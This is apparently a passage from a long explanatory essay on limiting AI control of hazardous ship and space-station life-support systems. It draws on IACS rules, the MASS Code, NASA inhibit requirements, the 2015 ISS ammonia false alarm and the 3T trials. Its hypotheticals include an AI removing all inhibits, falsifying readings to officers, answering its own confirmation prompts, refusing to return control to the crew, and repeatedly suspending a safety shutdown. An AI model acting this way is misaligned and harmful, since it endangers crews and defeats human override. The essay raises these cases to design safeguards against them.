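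Cabin ventilation fits Category II, since it keeps the ship habitable. Fire systems are harder to place. An earlier version, IACS's *UR E22* (2016), listed fire detection and fire-fighting as typical Category III systems. The 2023 list of examples leaves them out, though Category III still includes "vessel safety functions". The 2023 text also excludes systems that statutory regulations cover, and SOLAS covers fire-fighting. But the 2023 text's examples of excluded systems are for navigation, radio and loading, so a surveyor could decide that the exclusion covers fire-fighting or that it doesn't. A computer-controlled gas release would clearly meet the Category III definition, because a wrong command could kill people immediately.

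IACS also puts diagnostic and maintenance-support systems in Category I. An AI that reads sensor data and suggests repairs could reasonably start there, but it no longer belongs there if the owner later lets it change fan speeds. The society can demand information about a Category I system to make sure that it does not influence a more critical one, but someone has to tell the society about the new connection. Once the ship is in service, that is normally the owner's duty.

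E22 has a useful rule for AI that changes over time. Anyone altering approved software must first analyse the likely effects, then test the change, record it and be able to restore the old version. The rule covers new software versions, modified control logic and changes to adjustable parameters. A model that retrained itself every night on the ship's data would change its control logic every night, and it is hard to see how a crew could comply. The practical answer is to freeze the model between approved updates.

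The tests suit a simple controller better than a learned one. Suppose an AI reads 50 sensors, and each reading is either normal or high. That gives about 1.1 quadrillion combinations (2 to the power of 50), so the supplier can test only a tiny sample. A thermostat faces the same combinations, but it ignores all but one of the sensors, and an engineer can confirm this by reading its program.

The categories also depend on what happens when a system fails. An AI that cuts the air supply because its owner rewarded it for saving power might be working as built, in which case the failure analysis would show no fault. An assessor would need to base the category on the worst command the AI could send.

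### Separating the networks

Two more IACS rules deal with cyber intruders and apply to new ships from the same date as E22. *UR E26* covers the ship as a whole. It applies to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment, where a cyber incident could endanger people, the ship or the environment. This includes fire detection and extinguishing systems.

E26 requires designers to divide these systems into security zones. Each zone must be isolated from other networks or connected to them through a device that controls traffic, such as a firewall or a one-way link. Only explicitly allowed traffic may cross the boundary. Required safety systems need their own zones, physically separated from the rest, and the crew must be able to disconnect a zone without stopping its main functions.

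IACS's *UR E27* (2023) covers individual pieces of equipment. It requires security functions such as user identification, limits on what each user may do, and event logs, plus additional protections for equipment that communicates with an untrusted network. It does not apply to fishing vessels or to pleasure yachts not engaged in trade.

An AI that gets weather forecasts or software updates over the internet gives attackers a route into the ship's systems. Under E26, it belongs in a different zone from the fire system, which could send it data through a one-way link. An attacker who took over the AI then couldn't reach the gas-release controls.

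The zones offer less protection where the owner wants the AI to send commands. If the firewall allows fan-speed messages from the AI, it may pass one that sets every fan to zero, because the format is correct and the sender has permission. The fan controller needs its own minimum speed limit to reject that command.

### The code for autonomous ships

IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code, in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the responsible committee will set up a working group in December 2026 to plan a trial period. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

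The code, published in full in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), covers cargo ships and excludes warships. It applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even where people aboard handle the others, so a ship with a full crew can still come under it. Owners have to assess the risks to anyone aboard. If the ship leaves the conditions its designers planned for, it should enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm to human life. The code supplements SOLAS, so the FSS Code's rules on gas release continue to apply.

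Under the code, each ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The crew and any remote operators should be able to understand what the system is doing, check its decisions and override it. They should also have "ample time" and enough information to take over.

Nobody has ample time once carbon dioxide is flowing, so a designer could meet this provision for gas only by having a human decide before the release. The master may also be ashore, unable to look into the engine room to check whether anyone is still inside.

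The code is "technology neutral", and its chapter on software has no separate tests for learned systems. But some of its principles resemble those in AI policies. Software should be free of unintended bias, and people should be able to explain it "for all decision-making processes". A strict inspector might find that no large neural network meets the standard for explanation, because even its developers cannot fully explain its individual decisions, while a lenient inspector might accept a log of sensor readings and commands. Owners will not know which interpretation to expect until flag states have approved some ships under the code.

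### An AI that asks to slow the fans

Suppose a shipping company puts an AI energy optimiser on a new passenger ship. The AI can save power by slowing fans, since a fan's power use falls roughly with the cube of its speed. A fan running 20% slower moves about 20% less air but uses about half the electricity. The AI sends a request to slow the cabin fans overnight, then another to slow the fans in an engine room with a carbon dioxide system.

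| Rule | Cabin fans | Engine-room fans |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, ventilation | Crew can stop all the fans from two distant positions | Crew can stop the fans from outside; air flow must prevent oil vapour from building up |
| FSS Code, gas release | Does not apply, as cabins normally have sprinklers | Applies; no automatic release without the flag state's permission |
| E22 | Category II | Category II or III, depending on the ship |
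| E26 and E27 | Apply if a compromised system could endanger people | Apply |
| MASS Code | Does not apply to passenger ships | Does not apply to passenger ships |

The cabin request is fairly safe. With two people in a 30 m³ cabin and 60 m³ of fresh air an hour, the air would contain about 0.12% carbon dioxide. At the lower fan speed this would rise to about 0.14%, a change they would not notice. If the AI stopped the fan and the cabin were airtight, the level would take about a day to reach 4%, where symptoms begin. Real cabins leak, so it would take longer. This fits Category II, in which a failure could "eventually" cause danger.

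The optimiser would also have to be treated as Category II, even if its seller described it as a monitoring tool, because it changes the speed of Category II equipment. A surveyor would have to see it tested with the real fan controllers. E22 sets no minimum air flow for a cabin, so the designers should program one into the fan controller, for example 48 m³ an hour, and give the optimiser no way to change it. The optimiser could then save power at night without being able to stop the air flow.

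The engine-room request needs more care even when there is no fire. SOLAS, as reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Part B. Prevention of Fire and Explosion*, a Dutch government page, requires enough ventilation in normal conditions to prevent oil vapour from accumulating. Engines also need air to burn their fuel. If slower fans could quickly make the ship lose propulsion or electricity, the fan controls would belong in Category III. The minimum fan speed would therefore have to depend on which engines were running, and the controller should get that information from the engines, not from the AI.

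When a fire starts, the crew stop the fans, close the dampers and release carbon dioxide. The optimiser could undo this work by responding to the high temperature with a request for full ventilation, which would have been reasonable before the fire. If the fans restarted with the dampers open and changed the air 30 times an hour, they would halve the carbon dioxide concentration in about 83 seconds. A concentration of 33% would fall to about 17%, which is too low to keep the fire out but still high enough to kill people. The fans might also blow gas into places where people had taken shelter. The emergency stop must therefore block every restart until a crew member resets it by hand.

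The company might also be tempted to have the AI tell the officer at the release box whether the engine room is empty. The AI could count people with cameras and door sensors, and might well be more reliable than a hurried roll call. In another accident that WorkBoat describes, technicians had decided to discharge a ship's whole engine-room system, and the engineers who checked that everyone was out missed a Coast Guard inspector. His partner noticed he was absent, and a more thorough search found him before the release.

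An AI's count could have caught that mistake, and it would be a useful reason to delay. Relying on it to go ahead would be dangerous, because if a door sensor were broken, the count would miss a man lying behind a generator. The FSS Code keeps the AI from operating the controls, but it does not regulate what the AI tells the person who operates them. The company could allow the AI to report that someone may still be inside, but never that the room is clear.

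## The International Space Station: how software is kept from causing a catastrophe

Merchant-ship rules keep computers away from fire-fighting gas mainly by having a person release it. The International Space Station relies far more on software. Computers aboard and controllers on the ground send commands to equipment that could kill the crew. NASA therefore assumes that parts will fail and people will send wrong commands, and its safety rules specify how many such events the design must withstand.

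Two station documents contain most of these rules. NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (SSP 51721, 2019) applies to everything that flies to the station or operates there. NASA's *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements* (SSP 50038, 1995) sets minimum requirements for computers that control the station's systems. The second is more than thirty years old, but it still appears in NASA's *8.29*, a checklist for certifying software on crewed missions.

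### How NASA ranks a hazard

SSP 51721 ranks hazards by their worst credible outcome. The rank determines how many separate controls (measures that prevent the hazard) designers must provide.

| Rank | Worst outcome | What the design must withstand | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Bruises, superficial burns, loss of minor equipment | Left to the supplier's own practices | No set number |
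| Critical | Injury or illness that needs treatment but does not disable; loss of a major part of the station; a life-sustaining function with only one control left | Any one failure or operator error | 2 |
| Catastrophic | Death or disabling injury; loss of the station or a crew vehicle | Any two failures, any two operator errors, or one of each | 3 |

A hazard can be critical before anyone feels ill. If a station had three ways to remove carbon dioxide and lost two, the air would still be good, but one more failure would let carbon dioxide build up. An AI that switched off spare scrubbers to save power could cause this hazard while every reading in the cabin stayed normal.

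NASA also ranks the ways to control a hazard. Designers should first try to eliminate it. If they can't, they should add automatic devices such as relief valves, then alarms, and finally procedures and training. Training comes last because it is hard to verify that a crew member understands the purpose of a control, and because skills fade. Telling an AI never to open a vent is much like training a crew member, since it works only if the AI interprets the instruction correctly and follows it. Leaving out the wire between the AI and the vent eliminates that route to the hazard.

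Some parts, such as a station's hull, cannot have three backups, so NASA accepts generous strength margins and careful inspection instead. It allows this for structures, glass, pressure vessels and similar items, whose loads and strength engineers can calculate, but nobody has a comparable safety factor for a neural network.

### Three barriers, or three ways to keep working

A catastrophic must-not-work function, such as venting an occupied cabin, needs three independent inhibits. For example, a motor-driven valve could have three switches in its power supply, so that it stays shut as long as any one switch is open. NASA considers controls independent only if no single credible failure, event or environment can remove more than one of them.

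If a crew member, a ground controller or a computer can remove the inhibits by command, the designers must also provide monitoring for two of the three. For hazards that take more than 90 minutes to develop, checking once per orbit is enough. The monitoring circuit must not be able to power the valve or disable an inhibit. This restriction is relevant to an AI that is supposed only to read data, because a badly designed sensor connection can also carry current back into the equipment it monitors.

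A crew in a venting cabin would have only seconds to react, so monitoring would do little to help them, and the inhibits have to keep the valve from opening.

Must-work functions need redundancy instead. If losing carbon dioxide removal would be catastrophic, the crew must still be able to remove the gas after any two failures, which normally requires three independent ways of removing it. A computer that detects a fault in itself may respond by cutting power to a vent, but cutting power to the scrubbers would cause the hazard. Under SSP 51721, "fail safe" computer control is therefore an option only for must-not-work functions.

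An AI may also be able to turn off a must-work function. Removing carbon dioxide is one such function, so the scrubbers must not all stop at once. Designers can put inhibits on the shutdown command without adding any to the scrubbers' normal operation. The scrubbers then keep running by default, and a single mistaken command cannot stop them all.

### What a hazardous command has to pass

NASA calls a command hazardous if it can do any of the following, even if only in certain situations:

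- remove an inhibit;
- switch on a hazardous system that has no power;
- reduce redundancy or failure tolerance;
- create a hazardous condition;
- operate a system, such as a robot arm, that the crew has put into a safe state.

An order to switch off one spare scrubber counts as hazardous, even though the air would not change. On the station, no single command may cause a hazard, or weaken a control on a hazard while that hazard exists.

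Commands from the ground go through further checks. The control center's software blocks each hazardous command until an operator deliberately unlocks it. The software must show the operator which command they have selected, let them cancel it, check their permissions, and look for corrupted data. When an operator sends several commands as a chain, the center must confirm that each has succeeded before sending the next, and the whole chain may remove no more than one inhibit.

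SSP 50038 sets stricter requirements when software controls more of the barriers against a hazard. If software controls only one barrier, general requirements apply. If it controls more than one, the designers must also meet special requirements for must-work or must-not-work functions, or use computers that can themselves tolerate failures. This is sensible because when software controls only one of three barriers, the other two remain if it fails.

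NASA's handbook page *8.04* lists design rules drawn from SSP 50038 and from Constellation, a cancelled program to return astronauts to the Moon. Each inhibit should have its own command and its own control path. Commands should differ enough that a single flipped bit, which radiation can cause, cannot turn a harmless command into a dangerous one. Before running any sequence that could remove an inhibit, the software should check separate evidence that the action is appropriate.

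A single failure can take down the station's ordinary data network, so no safety-critical must-work function may depend on it. Equipment that uses the network for hazardous commands needs encryption, user authentication and protection against recorded commands being sent again. A flood of traffic must not weaken any safeguard. Computers that do not meet the safety requirements must have no command connection to hazardous functions.

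That last condition would restrict many AI systems without anyone having to judge how intelligent they are. A language model on a laptop could read procedures and advise the crew. But if the model could not meet SSP 50038, the laptop would have to be unable to send any command that removes an inhibit, directly or through another program.

### No single software event

NASA's *SWE-134*, a similar agency-wide rule, lists twelve requirements for safety-critical software. Software must start, restart and shut down in a known safe state. It must check its inputs and outputs, detect accidental changes to its memory, and reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. It must respond to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent harm. To override it, an operator must take two independent actions, such as touching a screen and then pressing a physical button.

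The most important rule for embedded AI is that "no single software event or action is allowed to initiate an identified hazard." But NASA's *8.09*, a guide to software safety analysis, warns that running a single script can remove every inhibit at once. Analysts must therefore check all stored sequences for this problem, including test scripts and those meant to make the vehicle safe.

The guide accepts that limiting every script to one inhibit is often impractical, because scripts let operators recover quickly from trouble and reduce typing mistakes. Where the limit is impractical, the guide recommends interlocks, checks on the vehicle's state, and triggers that depend on independent measurements. The station's limit of one inhibit per chain of ground commands is stricter than this general guidance.

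NASA's guide gives the example of a parachute that opens only if the software receives an "arm" command and then a "fire" command within five seconds. The two commands use different bit patterns. This protects well against a stray signal but does little against an AI that knows the procedure, because the AI can send both commands correctly every time, and checking their order doesn't establish whether it should be sending them.

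Under SSP 51721, NASA counts several inhibits as one if a single timer removes them all, because one fault in the timer can remove them together. By the same reasoning, three inhibits that one AI can remove count as one. An AI supplier might argue that the three commands are separate events, and that three simultaneous errors go beyond what the station's rules require a design to survive, but one fault in the AI could cause all three.

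NASA requires an operator to confirm hazardous or irreversible commands, and its human-rating standard for crewed spacecraft defines an operator as a human. If an AI could answer its own confirmation prompt, the confirmation step would have the same weakness as the alleged sequence aboard the *Nerpa*.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose a cabin vent has three inhibits, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission, so that it no longer blocks the vent. If the failures are fully independent, the chance of losing all three is:

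0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or 1 in a billion

Now suppose that 5% of each inhibit's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three together, such as an electrical surge. Let *p* be the chance that an inhibit fails and *β* the share of failures with a common cause. A simple estimate is:

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³

The first part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The second part is less than 1 in a billion, so it hardly affects the total. The vent is about 50,000 times more likely to open than in the first calculation.

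A fourth inhibit would not help much, because the common cause would defeat it too. Reducing the common-cause share from 5% to 1% would lower the risk to about 1 in 100,000. Separate wiring, power supplies and software can therefore reduce the risk more than another inhibit would.

An AI that can command all three inhibits adds another common cause of failure. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it wrongly removes them all during a mission, the total risk of losing all three is at least that high, however reliable the switches are.

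| Arrangement | Approximate chance that the vent opens wrongly |
|---|---|
| Three fully independent inhibits | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Three inhibits, 5% common-cause failures | 1 in 20,000 |
| Four inhibits, 5% common-cause failures | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI controls one of three inhibits and is certain to remove it; 5% common-cause failures in the other two | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI controls all three and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly removing them | 1 in 1,000 |

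The fourth row looks surprisingly good because, even if the AI always removed its own inhibit, the other two would still have to fail, and in this example their common causes already account for nearly all the risk. This holds only if the AI cannot influence the other inhibits indirectly. If it can falsify the reading an officer relies on to decide whether to remove them, it effectively controls all three.

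The figures depend on the assumptions that all the inhibits have the same failure rate, that a failed inhibit stays failed until the mission ends, and that a common cause always defeats every inhibit. The 5% share is illustrative. Monitoring and repair would lower the risk by leaving less time for failures to overlap. An attacker who controlled the AI would raise it by trying to open the vent deliberately instead of waiting for a random error.

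Showing that an AI is reliable enough to control all three inhibits would also take a lot of testing. After a run of independent trials with no failures, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Supporting a rate below 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 simulated missions without a failure, and supporting a rate below 1 in a billion would take three billion. The simulations would have to resemble real missions, including faults that nobody has seen before. NASA does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient proof of safety, because every such calculation rests on uncertain assumptions.

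A shared cause of failure is easy to miss on paper. In one of NASA's worked examples, a spacecraft unfolds its solar panels after sensors detect that the rocket's nose cone has separated. The hazard report lists three independent sensors, but analysts tracing the wiring find that two of them send their signals through the same converter, which a single electrical fault could disable. An analyst checking an AI's access would likewise need to trace its permissions through every account, script and service it can use.

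### When the crew must take over, and when they can't

NASA's *7.24* lists the requirements a spacecraft must meet before it can carry people on NASA missions. The spacecraft must tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, while the station must tolerate at least two. The spacecraft must also survive one mistaken action by an operator, even when a system has already failed.

NASA tells designers to consider what happens when software does the wrong thing as well as when it stops. Two identical computers running the same AI would protect against one computer breaking, but not against a mistake that both copies of the AI make. A spacecraft must also have a way to limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously, for example a separate, simpler component that rejects unsafe commands.

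NASA requires that the crew be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, except when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The exception is reasonable for a fast maneuver that no person could finish by hand, but it could become a loophole if an AI decides when it applies. An AI that wrongly believed the crew were about to kill themselves could refuse to return control of the air. Designers should decide in advance when the exception applies and write those conditions into simple software.

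Life-support overrides rarely need this exception, because a scrubber can stop briefly during the handover without hurting anyone. Requiring two independent actions adds a few seconds and prevents an astronaut from turning off automation by accidentally bumping a control. Neither action should require the AI's permission.

If smoke has overcome the crew, they cannot override the automation, and a system that waits for their confirmation may let them die. NASA's *HR-39* therefore requires the spacecraft to continue or safely manage the functions that keep people alive without help from Earth, and tells designers to consider an absent or incapacitated crew. This requirement is the best argument in the human-rating rules for giving automation real authority over life support.

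Simple automation can meet much of this rule, since a scrubber with its own controller keeps running whether or not anyone is awake. A more capable AI might help with an unfamiliar combination of faults, but giving it extra authority whenever the crew stop responding would be risky. An AI that could lower the oxygen could make the crew unresponsive and so gain that authority. Its emergency authority should be limited to specific actions, such as starting a spare scrubber, and the AI should not be able to extend it to venting or shutting down equipment.

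Commercial stations could follow the same pattern. *Commercial Human-Rated System Certification* (2018), a standard from the international space-safety association IAASS, has separate sections on must-work functions, must-not-work functions, independent inhibits and crew override.

### The false ammonia alarm of January 2015

On 14 January 2015 the crew evacuated the station's American side because of false data. Water carries heat away from equipment inside the American modules and passes it to ammonia in loops outside. Ammonia is toxic, and if it leaks through the heat exchanger that separates the two fluids, the water system can carry it into the modules. A rise in water pressure is one possible sign of such a leak.

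At about 4 a.m. Eastern time, the computers reported a pressure increase in one of the two water loops, and an alarm sounded. The six crew members put on emergency masks, moved to the Russian side and closed the hatch. According to *Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015), they had to shelter there twice that morning. ABC7 Chicago's *Alarm reported on space station, crew safe* (2015) says the crew checked the air, found the readings within limits and could then take off their masks.

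Controllers on the ground still could not rule out a leak, so they kept the crew behind the hatch. NASA's list of what shut down, reproduced in *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015* (Boucher, 2015), included one of the external ammonia loops, a water loop in the Node 2 module, and various equipment in Node 2, Node 3 and the Japanese and European laboratories.

The trouble came from an electronics unit in Node 2 that relays data. SpaceNews quoted William Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human exploration, as saying that its output "just happened to match the indication" of a pressure increase. After controllers turned the unit off and on again, the readings returned to normal. About 11 hours after the alarm, the crew went back wearing masks, tested the air again and found no ammonia.

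A faulty unit like this one could mislead an AI that acts on sensor data. A missing or impossible reading is easy to reject, but this reading looked like a real leak. It might have passed a check that the pressure was within the sensor's range, and an AI trained to recognize ammonia leaks might have reported one with great confidence. A second pressure sensor would have helped only if its signal did not go through the same unit.

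The air readings were more informative because they measured the danger directly and by a different method. They could not immediately rule out a leak, since ammonia could have reached the water without yet reaching the air near the crew. But they gave controllers a reason to investigate the electronics while everyone waited somewhere safe.

It made sense for the crew to act on doubtful data instead of waiting for better evidence. A real leak could have killed them, and acting was safe even if the data were wrong. They lost a day's work to the false alarm, but they could reverse everything they had done by opening the hatch and restarting the equipment.

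An irreversible response would have needed stronger evidence. If an AI had acted on the same false pressure reading and vented the American modules to clear the supposed ammonia, it would have killed any crew member still inside. Even the actual shutdown took equipment away from the crew, who could tolerate the loss partly because the Russian side had its own life support. Boucher's status list for the day shows the Russian oxygen generator and carbon dioxide remover running, while both American carbon dioxide removers were on standby.

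NASA's software guide applies similar reasoning to a fire alarm. In its example, a spacecraft stops adding oxygen to the cabin if two of three smoke detectors indicate a fire for five consecutive readings. This disables a must-work function, possibly because of a false alarm. The guide accepts this risk because a fire spreads quickly, while the crew in this example have an hour and a half before the lack of oxygen injures or kills anyone. They can put on suits and turn the oxygen back on by hand.

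An AI could send that kind of emergency request under the same conditions. The crew would need enough time to notice a mistake, a separate way to check it and a manual control the AI could not block. Few arguments for letting the AI close an oxygen valve for a few minutes would justify letting it stop the crew from reopening it.

### Where AI does not fit the old rules

SSP 50038 was not written with AI in mind. Bosch's master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Spaceflight Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), found that no governing standard covers the safe use of AI in the computers that control crewed spacecraft. It also found that SSP 50038 leaves out AI's probabilistic behavior, its opacity, and its dependence on training data.

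NASA's usual software checks show why opacity matters. Under the agency's guidance, tests of safety-critical code should exercise 100% of it, or the developers must explain why they can't. Each component should also have a complexity score of 20 or lower, based on the number of independent paths through its code. A neural network can do well on both measures because it repeats the same short set of calculations for every input, so one test might exercise nearly all its code. But its decisions depend mostly on millions or billions of learned numbers, which neither measure covers.

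Dependence on training data creates a different problem. An engineer can review the rule "sound an alarm if carbon dioxide exceeds 6 mmHg" without knowing how its author learned about carbon dioxide, but a learned detector may work well only in conditions similar to its training examples. If those examples came from a station with six people, the detector might misread normal air after a crew change brings the number to eleven, even though its code and stored numbers haven't changed since it passed its tests.

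Bosch sorts kinds of AI by four traits that affect safety:

- determinism, or whether the same input always produces the same output;
- transparency, or whether people can see why it produced that output;
- data dependency, or how much its behavior depends on its training data;
- failure predictability, or whether engineers can anticipate how it will go wrong.

These traits don't always occur together. A neural network with fixed weights can be fully deterministic, yet it may still respond to an unfamiliar combination of readings in a way nobody expected. Getting the same answer from it twice would show that it is consistent, but the answer could still be wrong.

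Bosch compares these traits with SSP 50038 and proposes additional requirements that define a safe operating envelope, the conditions under which an AI may work. She finds each category of AI suitable only under certain conditions and with its own restrictions, so she neither approves nor rejects AI as a whole. She then applies the requirements to examples from life support.

The station's existing rules suggest how such conditions could work. An opaque learned model could be acceptable for spotting early signs of scrubber failure if it only advises the crew and the ordinary alarms keep working without it. A model that adjusts a scrubber's air flow would need fixed limits outside its control and a simple controller that keeps working safely when the model stops. A model with access to the cabin vent should control at most one of the three inhibits, and there is rarely a good reason to give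 it any.

Bosch checked her framework against SSP 50038 and against approaches from other industries. These include the European aviation regulator's plan for AI, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that can arise without a malfunction, and UL 4600, a standard for making safety cases for autonomous products. Comparing documents can reveal missing requirements, but it cannot show that an AI that meets the framework's requirements would keep a crew alive. That would take tests with real life-support equipment, including some where the sensors give the AI believable but false readings.

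## NASA's trials of AI-run life support

NASA has tried AI on real life-support equipment, mostly in test chambers on the ground. In 1997, engineers at its Johnson Space Center in Houston let an AI control program move gases between a wheat crop and a sealed chamber with four people inside. A few years later, they used the same kind of program to control wastewater purification for more than a year. These trials are the strongest evidence that AI can run life support, but the International Space Station, which NASA was building at the time, had no such system.

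### Why the station has no supervisor

NASA's contractors were planning automatic control of cabin pressure, temperature and gases as early as 1966, according to *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019), a history by an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center. By the 1980s, the planners of Space Station Freedom, the forerunner of the International Space Station, wanted a computer to supervise all the separate machines and find faults.

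NASA tried AI control because recycling links the life-support machines. Water recovered from urine can feed the oxygen generator, and hydrogen from the generator can help turn carbon dioxide back into water, so a fault in one machine affects the others. Life support also looked like an easy place to start. *Space Station Freedom ECLSS*, a study from the station's planning years, pointed out that the equipment responds slowly, which gives a computer extra time to choose a strategy and diagnose faults.

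NASA cut back Freedom in 1991 and based the present station's life support on Freedom's machines. During the design work, engineers found supervisory control infeasible. Jones gives no single technical reason, but he cites a 1990 project report that had already expressed doubt about complete automation because it would have required changes to the basic processes and how engineers controlled them.

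NASA expected to add a supervisor later, but the equipment caused so much trouble in orbit that the agency concentrated on making each machine more reliable and easier to repair. The 2004 specification for the station's water system still required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery. NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement.

In 2019 the station still had a conventional controller for each machine and no advanced control above them. Jones attributes this partly to life-support engineers having only one working system, which was in orbit and hard to reach, whereas carmakers had spent decades improving automation on about a billion cars. The station's record is therefore not evidence that AI would control life support badly, because NASA never tried it there.

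### The three layers of 3T

The Houston engineers used a control program called 3T, for "three tiers", which they had already used on robots. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes its layers.

The bottom layer consists of "skills", small pieces of code connected to the hardware. One skill might turn a valve and another keep the water in a tank at a set level. The middle layer, the sequencer, has a library of written procedures and picks the one that suits the equipment's current state. The top layer, the planner, chooses and schedules tasks, such as harvesting wheat, based on goals, resources and deadlines.

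To flush salty water out of a purifier, the sequencer went through these steps:

1. Start the feed pump.
2. Stop the recirculation pump.
3. Turn the outlet valve to "reject", which relieves the pressure downstream.
4. Turn the main valve to "purge".
5. Turn the outlet valve to "tank".

For each valve, a skill sent the electrical signal, then waited three or four seconds for a position sensor to confirm that the valve had moved. If no confirmation came in time, the sequencer could try another procedure or put the equipment into a safe state, and the planner could make a new plan. The engineers called this "cognizant failure", meaning that each layer can detect its own failure and report it to the layer above.

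3T counts as AI because it reasons about goals and plans, but people wrote its procedures instead of training it on data, and an engineer could read those procedures to find out what it would do. Its record is therefore weak evidence about neural networks, which are opaque in the way that concerned Bosch.

### Four people and a chamber of wheat

In the autumn of 1997, two men and two women lived in a closed chamber for 91 days. Conventional machines recycled the air for three of them, and wheat in a second chamber recycled it for the fourth. 3T managed the gases that passed between the chambers for about 75 days, from 6 October to 19 December, according to *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002).

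The software controlled the flow of gases. It took oxygen from the plant chamber, stored it, and sent it to the crew or to an incinerator that burned their solid waste. It also injected carbon dioxide for the wheat, choosing whether to draw it from the crew's air, the incinerator or a pressurized bottle. The planner scheduled planting, harvests and incinerations, and could change the gas set points in the airlock that housed the incinerator.

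In earlier tests, engineers staffed the control console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With 3T, they needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. Even with an incineration every four days, the total was under 20 hours in most weeks.

People still calibrated the sensors, adjusted the control strategies and reconnected the incinerator's data before each burn. They also suspended carbon dioxide injection, the most dangerous command in the trial, whenever someone was in the plant chamber, so the software could not release the gas while it could hurt anyone. A closed hand valve, like the lock-outs on ships' gas systems, would be safer still.

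Schreckenghost and colleagues report mostly mundane problems from their two trials, such as computer breakdowns, network trouble and missing sensor data. Nutrient leaching killed some of the wheat, so the staff had to plant more and correct the nutrient balance by hand.

The trial showed that software could manage a crew's oxygen for weeks, but not that the crew could safely have depended on 3T alone. The wheat regenerated only a quarter of the crew's air. Other life-support machines still needed human operators, so, as Bonasso and colleagues point out, the staff never had to hand over complete control. The crew were also on the ground, with help just outside the door.

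### Sixteen months of recycled water

In the second trial, from January 2001 to April 2002, 3T ran four linked machines that turned wastewater into drinking-quality water. No crew depended on the water. Volunteers supplied urine and wastewater from showers. Bacteria removed organic matter and ammonia, a high-pressure membrane removed salts, and an evaporator recovered water from the leftover brine. Resin beds and ultraviolet lamps then treated the remaining impurities.

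The software handled about 200 sensors and actuators. It could run pumps, turn valves, switch heaters and lamps on and off, and shut down a machine whose pressure or temperature went out of range. People replaced worn parts and recalibrated sensors, and they discussed changes to the code at a weekly meeting. Engineers could watch the readings from their offices, but for security reasons they could send commands only from inside the laboratory.

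Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75% of the test. The 6,768 hours equal 282 days, somewhat less than the full sixteen months. Even when the software ran unattended, an engineer on duty checked the system every six hours, including at weekends.

The 84 hours of lost time would be tolerable for many life-support machines if they came in short stretches. In the earlier example of four people in a 100 m³ cabin, a scrubber that stopped for six hours would let carbon dioxide rise from 0.3% to about 0.9%, which is above NASA's limit but far from disabling. The state in which a failure leaves the equipment matters more, and the trial went badly in that respect at first.

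About every six weeks, corrupted data from the network stopped the sequencer. Its unread messages piled up, and after about an hour the message server crashed, which also stopped the skills. This typically happened at night, when the laboratory was empty, and left the pumps and valves at their last settings. In one case, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the resin beds, which the staff had to repack by hand. In another, the membrane unit drew in air at high pressure, which ruined the membranes.

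The engineers then gave each machine's low-level controller a watchdog timer. If a controller heard nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it put its machine into a protected state, for example by turning off a heater and a pump. The timers protected the equipment from network failures for the rest of the test.

A ship would need the same safeguard, with a protected state suited to each function. On losing contact with an AI, a scrubber's controller should keep the scrubber running, and a vent's controller should close the vent. The crash also took about an hour to develop, so a designer can't assume that a failing supervisor will stop cleanly.

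An earlier failure had made the team distrust the software. In the spring of 2000, during preliminary tests, a power supply began to fail. The computers reset, the pumps stopped, and the bacteria, which could survive only five or six hours without feed water, died overnight. Growing new colonies took two weeks. After more resets, the staff ran the equipment by hand because they thought the pumps were less likely to fail than the controls. They monitored it around the clock until the repaired control system detected a broken pump.

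Bonasso and colleagues report that unattended nights were allowed in the main trial after about one month. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that this happened after three months.

The staff also needed to stop the software from interfering with their work. When they cleared clogged tubes by hand, the pressure fell and triggered an automatic shutdown. The engineers added a button that suspended the shutdown for twenty minutes but left its warning on. The protection then came back by itself, which is a good design for a bypass because people in a hurry forget to turn things back on. But an AI that could press the button every twenty minutes could suspend the protection indefinitely, so only a person should be able to press the button.

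The planner was little used for most of the trial because the four machines mainly reacted to their own inputs. Then an engineer asked whether it could help with clogging in eight sets of tubes. Bacteria were growing inside them, and staff were coming in at night and on weekends to blow them clear. The team wrote a scheduler that compared each tube's pressure once an hour with the maximum staff had set for it, ranked the tubes, and sent extra air through one that needed it.

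Bonasso and colleagues say that without this scheduler the bacterial unit would not have stayed usable past the middle of the test. They call the scheduler their best AI success, though they acknowledge that the scheduling problem was simple. By the end, the software was clearing a tube every hour, day and night, and people still had to help with the worst ones.

3T remained in use after the trial. In *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing*, Bonasso describes a version that ran a wastewater distiller during a year-long test and let people take over part or all of it.

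### A controller that learned in a simulator

While the 3T team wrote procedures by hand, other researchers tried to have a computer discover its own through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favors the actions that bring higher rewards.

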